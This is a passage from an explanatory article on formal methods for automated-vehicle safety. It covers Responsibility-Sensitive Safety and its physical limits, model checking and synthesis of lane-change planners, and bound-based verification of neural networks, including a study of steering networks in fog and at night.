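This means that if condition $A$ is true at the start, the manoeuvre $\alpha$ will finish with $B$ true and $S$ will be true throughout. For a car pulling over, $B$ might be "stopped on the shoulder" and $S$ "no collision". Engineers can split a long manoeuvre into steps and prove each one separately, as long as each step ends in a condition from which the next can safely start.

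For the turn, the manoeuvre was to brake as hard as possible. The researchers wanted a condition on the two cars' positions and speeds under which this would be safe. Their program found it in a couple of minutes, with some simple hints from a human, by working backwards from the states in which both cars occupied the crossing point.

They then tested the condition on 2,916 starting situations, simulating eight behaviours of the oncoming car for each:

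| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| At least one collision | 0 | 558 |
| No collision | 2,296 | 62 |

The zero was expected from the proof. The count of only 62 false alarms is more useful, because it shows that the condition is not much stricter than necessary, at least for this manoeuvre. In some of the 558 dangerous situations, only a few of the eight behaviours led to a crash, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the danger.

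The model assumes that the oncoming driver brakes once the turning car is in the way. It gives both cars the same response time, which was 0.3 seconds in the trial, compared with 1.15 seconds for the first driver model in UN Regulation 157. The simulated drivers followed the proof's assumption, so the experiment could not have shown whether it was realistic. The model also includes only two cars.

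### When the road differs from the formula

Some of the most detailed objections to RSS concern physics. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what can change a car's braking rate. The paper came from a joint project to check and improve RSS, and Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's owner.

RSS treats $b_{\min}$ as a fixed number, but on a downhill road the available braking is roughly

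$$b=g\,(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $\theta$ the angle of the slope. On flat, dry tarmac with $\mu$ = 0.8, a car can brake at 7.8 m/s². On a slope of one in ten this falls to 6.8. On ice, with $\mu$ = 0.1, the same slope leaves nothing at all. The car can't stop, and no following distance is safe.

Curves also reduce the grip available for braking. If the tyres can provide 10 m/s² in total and the car needs 6 m/s² to follow the bend, 8 m/s² is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. Brakes work less well when they overheat or get wet, and tyres wear down.

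Conditions can also differ between the two cars or change during a stop. If the front car in the example is on dry road and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car behind is on ice and manages only 1 m/s², the safe distance grows from 83 metres to about 455. This can happen without either driver breaking an RSS rule, since a car that is keeping the safe distance can drive onto ice a second later.

The limit on the front car's braking is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but some owners fit better tyres or brakes. An automated car behind cannot know this.

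Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula fails if the rear car has the better brakes, and they supply an extended formula that covers this case. This is the mid-braking collision that Rizaldi's case analysis was designed to catch. For the two example cars there, the RSS formula without acceleration gives 21.25 metres, but they need 23.5. The original proof excludes such cases by assuming that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, a condition Hasuo (2022) calls crucial in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. An engineer could easily break it by entering the true figures for a sports car behind an old lorry.

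To solve the wider problem, they propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "wet and downhill", and proving safety separately in each. They argue against putting probabilities into the formula, since that would give up much of the benefit of a proof, and against using a "worst case" that is only usually the worst, which in their words "simply buries the problem". With separate regions, a car could keep a short distance on a dry road and a long one on a wet hill. The proof would hold as long as the car had picked the right region, but whether it had would remain a matter of probability. Separating the two questions seems sensible, although the approach would still fail on a patch of black ice if the car did not recognise the ice in time.

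### Caution and traffic flow

Choosing pessimistic values is one way to handle uncertain numbers, but it means each car needs more road space. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the 108 km/h example. The last column assumes that all cars are five metres long and keep exactly the safe distance.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 83 m | 1,230 |
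| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m | 2,310 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
| Front car may stop dead | 139 m | 750 |
| Wet road halves both braking rates | 151 m | 690 |

Assuming that the rear car brakes harder almost doubles the capacity of the road, but the assumption is then more likely to be wrong. A car in good condition on a dry road can usually brake at 8 m/s², so a $b_{\min}$ of 4 m/s² leaves a much larger reserve for worn tyres or rain than a $b_{\min}$ of 6 m/s².

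Response time has a similar effect. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that offload part of their driving computation to remote computers. If the connection added 0.2 seconds to the response time in the example, the safe distance would grow from 83 to 94 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if $b_{\max}$ were infinite, a car would have to treat everything ahead of it as stationary, and normal traffic would be impossible. The values they want regulators to set could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads. Their follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), argues that driver-assistance systems could prevent most serious crashes without reducing traffic flow. It proposes a preventive system that intervenes earlier than automatic emergency braking, which acts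 only once a crash is close.

The speed RSS permits where pedestrians may be hidden depends heavily on these choices, which the mathematics cannot settle. RSS cannot require a car to expect someone to run out from behind every parked vehicle at any possible speed, so it limits how fast a hidden person is assumed to move. The original paper says a car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out in front of it. On the street with the parked vans, that assumption could make 50 km/h acceptable. If a regulator instead required cars to allow for a running child, the same formulas would require a lower speed.

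The main industry response is IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should make in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. It doesn't require developers to use RSS, and it leaves the numerical values open. An assessor can use the standard to ask a manufacturer for its value of $b_{\max}$ and the data behind it, but two cars that follow the standard could still keep very different distances.

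### Responsibility is not a theorem

RSS includes two claims about a car that responds properly: that it will not collide if others keep to the assumptions, and that it has behaved responsibly. Hasuo points out that only the first is a theorem in the strict sense. Nobody has mathematically defined "recklessly" or "be careful" as people use those words, so nobody can prove that a formula captures them. Hasuo still thinks informal arguments for the second claim are valuable for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and for deciding who is liable.

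The formulas can also assign responsibility in ways that many people would reject. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the problem of a car that helps someone by departing from its proper response. Suppose a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child, although $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s², and the car behind hits the braking car. If the rear car did everything RSS required, the driver who braked is responsible for the crash under RSS.

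In other crashes, nobody is clearly responsible under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another on a motorway when the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, which the following car then hits because it can't stop in time. To be safe from this at 108 km/h, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would need a gap of 45 metres, and drivers commonly leave less, according to the paper. RSS therefore lets the following car assume that the front car is keeping its own safe distance. Here the front car broke that rule but was not in the crash, and the car that hit the stationary vehicle had complied with RSS.

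Researchers still use RSS to analyse blame, though not always as the main test. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) creates dangerous situations in simulation, then replaces the automated driver with a reference driver to see whether the reference driver would have avoided the crash. The main reference is a model linked to UN Regulation 157 that brakes gradually as danger increases, which is closer to human braking than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe". RSS is one of two secondary checks.

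### Rules for every situation, and planners that obey them

To prove a whole journey safe, engineers would need an RSS rule for every situation in it. Hasuo expects compiling these rules to take enormous effort, since even the single-lane case needs a careful proof. But a correct rule remains valid, so engineers can keep adding new rules without redoing the old ones.

Gaps in the list can cause trouble in practice. Haydon and colleagues cite tests in the CARLA simulator in which an automated driver using an RSS software library behaved dangerously at a junction, because the library was essentially applying the rule for following a car in a single lane.

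The proofs also don't depend on how a planner reaches its decisions, so RSS suits learned planners. But someone still has to show that a particular planner obeys the rules, which Hasuo considers hard for any system with machine learning and complex optimisation. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) avoids the problem by treating the planner as a black box and using RSS to decide when a simpler controller should take over.

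## Proofs about hand-written decision software

A proved driving rule helps only if the planner's program carries it out correctly. A hand-written planner is easier to check than a learned one because it makes a limited number of explicit choices, such as "wait" or "go". Engineers can search a finished program for errors by model checking, or use synthesis, in which a computer generates the program from the requirements.

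### Model checking a small planner

Imagine a program that manages lane changes. In every cycle it receives a request from the route planner (left, right or none) and a report on whether the lane on the indicated side is free. It has three modes:

- **Idle:** If a request arrives, switch on the indicator on that side and go to Waiting.
- **Waiting:** If the request disappears, switch off the indicator and go back to Idle. Otherwise, if the lane is free, go to Moving and steer towards the requested side.
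- **Moving:** Once the car is in the new lane, switch off the indicator and go back to Idle.

The requirement is that the car only ever moves to the side it is indicating:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{Moving}\ \rightarrow\ \text{steering side}=\text{indicated side})$$

A state of this program consists of its mode, its indicator and its steering. A model checker starts in Idle and lists every state that any input could lead to in one cycle. It then does the same from each of those states and continues until no new ones appear. This program has seven reachable states, and two of them break the requirement. The tool returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps leading to one of them:

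| Cycle | Request | Right lane | Mode | Indicator | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | Idle | Off | Straight |
| 1 | Right | – | Waiting | Right | Straight |
| 2 | Left | Free | Moving | Right | Left |

The request changed while the car was waiting, and the program steered into the left lane after checking the right one. A tester who kept each request constant until the lane change was over would never see this error.

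An engineer can correct the program by making it steer towards the indicated side instead of the requested one. The program can then reach only five states, all of which meet the requirement. This is a proof because no sequence of inputs, however long, can lead to any other state.

### Generating a planner from its requirements

*Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* (Krook, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compares two kinds of synthesis. In one, supervisory control theory, engineers list the possible events and mark which ones the planner can prevent. For example, it can prevent its own car from changing lanes but not a traffic light from changing colour.

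An algorithm first removes every state that breaks a requirement. It then removes any state where an event the planner can't prevent would lead to a removed state, and any state from which the car can no longer reach a chosen goal. It repeats this second step until no more states can be removed. The result is a "supervisor", which blocks only the events that would lead to a removed state.

A traffic light shows why the algorithm has to work backwards. The public summary of *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* points out that a car approaching a green light must always be able either to stop or to get through on amber. Suppose amber lasts three seconds, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². At 80 km/h it needs 73 metres to stop, but it covers only 67 metres before the light turns red. A car 70 metres away when amber appears can do neither. The algorithm would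 therefore remove the state "80 km/h, 70 metres away, green light", although nothing has gone wrong yet. At 70 km/h the car needs 57 metres to stop and covers 58 in three seconds, so it can always either stop or get through.

The other kind, reactive synthesis, treats driving as a game between the planner and its surroundings. The engineers write a formula of the form

$$\text{assumptions about the surroundings}\ \rightarrow\ \text{guarantees by the planner}$$

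and the algorithm looks for a strategy that keeps the guarantees whatever the surroundings do within the assumptions. Reactive synthesis can guarantee that a car eventually changes lanes if gaps keep appearing, while a supervisor only ensures that the lane change remains possible. A supervisor also leaves every safe choice open, whereas reactive synthesis produces one response to each input. The computing time can grow extremely fast with the length of the formula, so Krook used a restricted class of formulas that is much quicker to solve.

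Like RSS, both methods must assume limits on how other drivers behave, because otherwise the only safe planner would be one that never changes lanes.

### A car that indicated right and moved left

The error in the small planner is based on a real one, although its cause in the example is invented. The Swedish company Zenuity was developing a program that managed the stages of a lane change. A study by Zita and colleagues had found that under certain circumstances the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked a stricter version of the requirement with three tools:

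| Tool | Method | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremica | Supervisory control theory | A hand-made model with 76 locations and 20 variables | Error found, with a 43-event counterexample |
| TLA+ | Model checking | A hand-made model of 250 lines and 20 variables | Error found, with a 5-step counterexample |
| SPARK | Proof about source code | The program, rewritten in the SPARK language | Inconclusive |

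Supremica combined the 76 locations (roughly, points in the program) with the possible values of the variables and the requirement, which produced 1,522,117 reachable states. It still found the error in less than a second. Its counterexample is longer than the TLA+ one because its model represents individual lines of code as events, while one step in the TLA+ model can cover a whole function.

In SPARK, programmers state what must be true before each procedure runs and what will be true afterwards, and the tool tries to prove that the procedure guarantees the second whenever the first holds. It proved most of these statements automatically, but not the one about the indicator. Such a failure can mean that the code is wrong or that the tool needs more intermediate statements, and Selvaraj and colleagues could not tell which without further manual work. They found SPARK better suited to checking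 for errors such as division by zero, which are awkward to represent in the other two tools.

Krook and colleagues had tried to repair the same program by synthesis. The simplest supervisor they could generate as a separate state machine had 700 states, too many for a person to inspect. Supremica can also express a supervisor as extra conditions on the original model, and these showed that the supervisor had restricted the program's inputs without repairing the program. In the small planner, this would be like preventing the route planner from changing its decision. The repair failed mainly because the model, which Zita and colleagues had built to find errors, didn't separate the planner from its surroundings.

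People still need to understand a synthesized planner. It will meet every formal requirement, but an engineer may have written a requirement wrongly or left one out. Krook found that these planners become very hard to understand once they have more than about 20 closely connected states.

### Stopping safely, and the growth of the state space

Krook and colleagues also designed a program that decides when a car must abandon its trip and stop at the roadside. The car drives between two car parks, and another component keeps a path to a safe stopping place up to date. The program must switch to that path if satellite positioning fails, or if the car is about to reach the end of its planned path and no new one has arrived. One requirement was

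$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{goal}\ \vee\ \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\text{stopped safely}$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". In other words, the car either keeps reaching its destinations for ever, or at some point it stops safely and stays there. The researchers alternated between designing the program and checking it with the model checker Spin. Simulations and drives in a test vehicle then revealed no further errors, although neither was exhaustive.

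The model tracked the car's position along a path of up to 1,500 steps, and Spin could not handle much more. In a separate synthesis experiment with two cars on a ring road, Supremica came close to its memory limit when the road was only 100 steps long. These limits arise because each variable or car added to a model multiplies the number of possible states, which engineers call the state-space explosion. A car with 100 possible positions and 10 possible speeds has 1,000 states, two such cars have a million, and three have a billion.

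As one remedy, Krook and colleagues later used a coarser model that treats all positions on a path as a single state in which the car is either driving or stopped. The planner generated from this model works for paths of any length, but someone has to show separately that the car can stop before its path ends.

Krook also developed a method that automatically makes models coarser by grouping combinations of position and speed that allow the same futures. In an example from the thesis, a vehicle has a top speed of 2 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s², so it needs four metres to stop from top speed and one metre from 1 m/s. The method separates the states in which the vehicle can still stop before the end of its path from those in which it can't. Within each group, the exact position and speed no longer matter to the requirement. The method also allows for disturbances that the planner doesn't control.

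Krook proves that some planner can enforce a requirement in the coarse model if and only if some planner can enforce it in the detailed model, as long as the requirement doesn't refer to the next time step. The drawback is that the coarse model omits durations, so one of its steps might represent a millisecond or an hour.

Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, simplify space instead, by dividing a motorway into a grid of cells. Their logic can name vehicles and refer to the cells around them. For example, the formula

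$$\mathbf{G}\,@_{\text{our car}}\,\neg\,\text{Front}\,(\text{other car})$$

means that the other car is never in the cell directly ahead of ours.

Even a small grid allows a huge number of traffic sequences. Three cars on a grid of five by three cells have 3,375 arrangements, and ten successive arrangements can form about 10³⁵ sequences. If each car can only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, at most about 10²² remain. Two of the three checking algorithms by Tulcan and colleagues use restrictions of this kind, and they were exponentially faster than the basic one on scenarios such as overtaking and following. The group proposes using them offline, for example to generate test cases. The grid does not represent braking distances, so engineers would still need a separate proof that the car can carry out the plan safely.

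Model checking can also run on board. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) used it to plan a robot's movements as it drove, and called this a first step.

### Checking a motorway planner during development

Engineers at Bosch and at Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, made model checking part of the development of a commercial motorway driving system. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), König, Heinzemann and colleagues described how they checked more than 1,000 lines of C++ that decide when the car should move to a faster lane.

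Their tools automatically translated the code into a model and connected it to simulated traffic on three straight lanes. Every second, each other car could take any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² and could start or abandon a lane change. These moves were allowed only if the automated car could still avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². The requirement was that the automated car never hit a car in front.

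The model checker found two serious errors. In the first, the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. That car pulled out of the lane and accelerated, while another car further ahead braked hard. The planner treated the road as clearing, so its own car sped up and crashed. Tracking two cars, or any other fixed number, would not solve the problem, because a longer row of cars could pull out and reveal a stationary one. König and colleagues conclude that the planner's car must keep enough distance for the worst case, which concerns the driving rule as well as the code.

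The second error involved two cars entering the middle lane from opposite sides. The planner checked only neighbouring lanes, so it didn't consider a car two lanes away. It also waited two seconds between deciding to change lanes and starting to move, and by then the other car was moving into the same space.

The team reproduced both crashes in a simulator with the full driving software. Ordinary testing could also have found them, according to König and colleagues, but with considerably more effort. The running times show how quickly the task grows:

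| Other cars | Search limited to a set number of steps | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute or less | 1–7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

A limited search can find errors but can't prove there are none. The figures also leave out runs that never finished, including some that had been going for weeks. More importantly, the planner still contained errors during these runs, so none of the times show how long a proof of safety takes. The team did prove that a simplified planner of about 100 lines meets the requirement, after correcting both errors in it. That planner and the tools are public in *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"*.

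König and colleagues consider the method impractical for most AI-based planners. The same tools could in principle analyze a neural network written in C++, but the calculation would take too long and raise numerical problems.

Testing can handle larger programs, but it doesn't cover them completely. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the structure of the planning code in Baidu's Apollo, a level 4 system, to build test scenarios. The tests ran 84% of the planner's functions but covered only 63% of its decisions.

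### What the proof leaves to everyone else

All these results concern models, and *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars* (Krook, 2019) notes that any modelling error invalidates the proof. Selvaraj and colleagues translated Zenuity's code by hand, and someone would have to update such a translation whenever the code changed. Automatic translation, as at Bosch and Cariad, reduces that work, but the translator may contain errors too. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) tries a third approach, in which an algorithm learns a model from the driving software. The thesis also gives guidelines for finding subtle modelling errors that could make a faulty design look safe.

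The model of the traffic matters as much as the model of the code. If it allows behaviour that never occurs in reality, the tool may report false crashes, which engineers can rule out by replaying them in a simulator. The tool may also miss a crash if the model leaves out something real drivers do, and then engineers have nothing to replay. König and colleagues therefore made their simulated drivers harsher than most real ones. They also assumed perfect sensors and moved time forward in one-second steps. Two five-metre cars approaching each other at a combined 20 m/s get 20 metres closer with each step, so they could in principle pass through each other between steps. König and colleagues say it is unclear what a proof in their model would mean for the real car.

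Krook sets out what else a safety case would need. The proof has the form

$$\text{surroundings}\wedge\text{sensing}\wedge\text{planner}\wedge\text{actuators}\ \rightarrow\ \text{no crash}$$

where each term on the left is a formal model. The proof establishes only the arrow. Engineers then need separate evidence that the real sensors, planner and actuators never do anything their models exclude, and that real traffic in the operational design domain (ODD) matches the model of the surroundings. Each model therefore becomes a formal requirement on the part it describes.

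The small lane-change planner, for instance, takes "free" as an input from the sensors. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and needs four seconds to change lanes. If nobody drives faster than 130 km/h, a car in the next lane can come up to 33 metres closer in that time. The sensors may then report the lane as free only if there is no car within 33 metres behind, plus a safety margin. On a German autobahn without a speed limit, a driver doing 200 km/h would come 111 metres closer. The planner's code and its proof would be the same in both places, but the sensors would have to detect cars more than three times as far away.

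### Combining situations into a journey

A proof for a three-lane motorway does not cover the junction at the end of the slip road. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a car meets only three types of situation: following a road with no junction in view, merging into a road or lane where others have priority, and crossing a junction. They construct safe driving policies for each type. In a risky situation, the car first limits its speed until it has dealt with the danger, and then accelerates.

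They prove that if the policy for each type of situation is safe and the car moves correctly from one to the next, the whole journey is safe. This saves a lot of work, because a journey through 20 situations can combine the three types in about 3.5 billion ways, but there are only nine kinds of transition between them.

The transitions between policies are essential, because two policies that are each safe on their own can be unsafe in sequence. Suppose a junction comes into view only 50 metres ahead, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². It can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 65 km/h or less. An open-road policy that allowed 80 km/h there might be safe on the road itself, but the junction policy would take over too late for the car to stop before the junction.

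The theorem also assumes that a separate perception system supplies an accurate map of the surroundings and that other road users obey the traffic rules, so it does not cover a driver who runs a red light. The model contains only vehicles, traffic signals and a road map, which excludes many situations that matter in cities. Covering a child who runs out between parked vans would require adding pedestrians to the model and proving a policy for them.

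## Proofs about trained networks

The model checkers that engineers at Bosch and Cariad used would take far too long on a neural network, so researchers have built separate tools. Training is over by the time the car drives, so the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, no longer change. The tools can therefore treat the network as a fixed, though very long, formula. A proof shows that no input in a given set, such as every speed from 0 to 50 km/h, can produce a forbidden output.

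### Bounding the output

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. It passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one input and two of these units could be

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

Suppose $x$ measures how close an obstacle is, from 0 to 1, and $y$ measures how hard the car brakes. As $x$ rises, $y$ rises to 0.5 and then stays there. An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.6.

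The simplest method follows the range of each quantity through the network. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Since $x-0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove anything about 0.6, because the calculation allows $x$ to be 0 in one unit and 1 in the other, although both receive the same $x$.

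Linear bounds avoid this by keeping $x$ in the formulas. On this range the first ReLU equals $x$. The second has a bend at 0.5, so a tool encloses it between two straight lines, for example 0 below and $x/2$ above. The output then lies between $x/2$ and $x$, which gives bounds of 0 and 1.

Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the bend. Below 0.5 the second unit is off, so $y=x$ and the output runs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are on, so $y=x-(x-0.5)=0.5$. The two halves together give the exact range, 0 to 0.5, which completes the engineer's proof. Simple ranges would still give 0 to 1 on the upper half, so the split works only because the linear formulas let $x$ cancel.

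A better line would have made the split unnecessary. The second ReLU is never less than $x-0.5$, so $y$ is never more than 0.5. The best tools search for such lines automatically, but in larger networks they usually have to split too.

### Exact answers and their cost

In this method, called branch and bound, the tool calculates bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats. It can split the range of an input or consider a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. A solver is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. This is possible because a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once every unit is fixed as on or off.

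Verification is difficult because there are so many combinations to check. Thirty undecided units have about a billion combinations, and for 5,152 units the number of combinations is 1,551 digits long. Good bounds usually, but not always, let a tool discard most combinations without checking them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that exact verification is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The NP-completeness result comes from the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks.

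A set of test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why verification is difficult. Its designer turned logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and it has a solution if all of them can be true at once. This clause is false only when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all the others. A network can have one such unit for each clause, and further units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input sets every clause unit to zero. A tool that could verify every network quickly could therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

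NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The puzzles in the competition had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Four of the 13 tools still solved all 100 puzzles, with a limit of roughly 100 seconds per puzzle.

### What current tools can prove

The competition's main track, which the organisers ran in July 2026, had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Its results varied widely between types of network:

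| Networks | Size | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 units each | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | Seven-layer networks | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

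The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's structure and the set of inputs, as well as the network's size. Most of the image problems concern tiny changes to a picture. For the vision transformers, each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. A proof that a network still recognises a pedestrian after such a change doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step to the left.

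The ACAS Xu networks are the closest to tactical decisions. Each takes five numbers describing two aircraft and picks one of five turn advisories. When researchers first verified these networks, the problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

Engineers could verify a small learned planner in the same way if it worked from a description of the scene. For the left turn, they could try to prove that the network scores "wait" above "go" for every oncoming car that is up to 150 metres away, is travelling at between 30 and 100 km/h, and would arrive in less than seven seconds. This would be a proof about a driving decision, but it would cover only a single moment and assume the distance and speed are correct. A network that works directly from images is harder to verify, because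 nobody has defined which images contain an oncoming car.

The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. Some errors are hard to detect. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But the designers of that problem set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the results do not show whether the extra proofs were sound.

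Another weakness is that many tools reason about exact numbers, while a car's computer rounds them. In a set of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 properties and two other tools found counterexamples to 17, so at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample. The rules accept a counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001, but don't treat it as refuting another tool's proof. An engineer could allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the car needs. Certification would also be easier if the tools produced proofs that a separate, simpler program could check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

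### Four steering networks in bad visibility

Ghalan and colleagues applied linear bounds to end-to-end driving in September 2026. They trained four networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3, two on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each network steered using images from one front camera, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph (32 km/h).

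To describe fog to the verifier, the team first tried a physical formula. It produced realistic-looking images, but the networks reacted to them much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. Instead, the team rendered each camera position twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, and blended the two images:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

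The verification then involved one unknown, the strength $s$, instead of the 7,056 values in a highway network's input image. The team divided the range of $s$ into 16 intervals and calculated bounds for each.

They also needed a limit on the steering error. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, so the car can drift 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) to either side. At speed $v$, with a distance $L$ between the axles, a constant steering error $\Delta$ moves the car sideways by about $v^2T^2\Delta/2L$ in $T$ seconds. The largest acceptable error is therefore

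$$\Delta_{\max}=\frac{2L\times 0.668}{v^2T^2}$$

which is about 0.84 degrees with the team's values. They compared this limit with the average error over a whole lap, because brief errors to the left and right largely cancel out. When they tried using the worst single image instead, the test rejected networks that drove well.

The table shows the largest drift on laps driven at full strength, and whether the calculation proved that the steering error would stay within the limit:

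| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 1.32 ft, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.37 ft, proved | 0.85 ft, proved | 0.54 ft, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | 1.95 ft, not proved | 1.00 ft, not proved | 2.19 ft, proved |

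On the highway, the calculation agreed with the driving in all six cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had chosen $T$ (1.85 seconds) by observing how much steering error made cars leave the lane on the same highway. However, every highway verdict stays the same over a range in which the longest $T$ is 1.7 times the shortest. The arterial is a fairer test because the team reused the highway value there. The calculation agreed with the driving in four of the six arterial cases.

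For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the calculated steering error exceeded the limit in partial-strength fog and low sun, at 1.01 times the limit with 41% fog and 1.87 times with 60% low sun. At full strength, the error was 0.69 times the limit in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both.

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases, but they never drove the car at intermediate strengths, so the failures predicted there are untested. The car did leave its lane on every lap in both conditions, but the team drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The calculation doesn't explain these departures. The average may have hidden a large error on one bend, or the car may have begun to drift and then seen the road from angles missing from the recorded images.

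In the two cases where the network drove cleanly without a proof, the proof failed because the calculation lets the strength change between camera positions, which are about 14 metres apart. On the arterial, that allows an unlimited number of patterns over 133 positions, and the calculation covers them all in a few minutes. For the network trained in all conditions, some patterns in fog and at night push the steering the same way at every position, and the average error reaches about 1.2 times the limit. The network really does exceed the limit on these patterns, so loose bounds are not the reason the proof fails. These failures matter only if such patterns could occur. Fog can be patchy, but the time of day does not change between noon and midnight every 14 metres along a road.

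The blended images raise a similar doubt, since mixing a noon image with a night image does not produce a picture of dusk. The proofs also measure only how much the weather changes the steering, not how well the network steers in clear conditions. This may be why one case passed with a drift of 2.19 feet, the entire available margin.

The experiment involved no tactical decisions. The networks didn't choose a speed, a gap or a lane, and a conventional controller steered through the arterial's two junctions. The allowed steering error is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 mph the same formula would allow only about 0.09 degrees.

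Current learned planners are much larger than these networks. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that Nvidia released openly in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. It also uses transformers, which were difficult to verify with the competition's tools even at 70,000 parameters. Faster computers alone are unlikely to make planners of this size verifiable, but engineers could train a smaller network to imitate a large one and verify the smaller one. Ghalan and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that wide networks with few layers were easier to verify than deep ones.

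### From one output to a whole drive

A network can give an acceptable output at every moment and still cause a crash, because each action changes what the car meets next. Reachability analysis accounts for this effect. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the network's output over the whole set, and uses the physics of the car to calculate every state the car could be in a moment later. It then repeats this from that larger set. If none of the sets contains a collision, no drive that starts in the initial set can crash during the period analyzed.

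Sasaki and colleagues report a yearly comparison of tools for this task. One of its 12 problems is a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units. The car it controls travels at about 30 m/s, at least 79 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes at about 2 m/s². CORA, one of the tools, took three seconds to prove that for the next five seconds the rear car stays at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind the front car.

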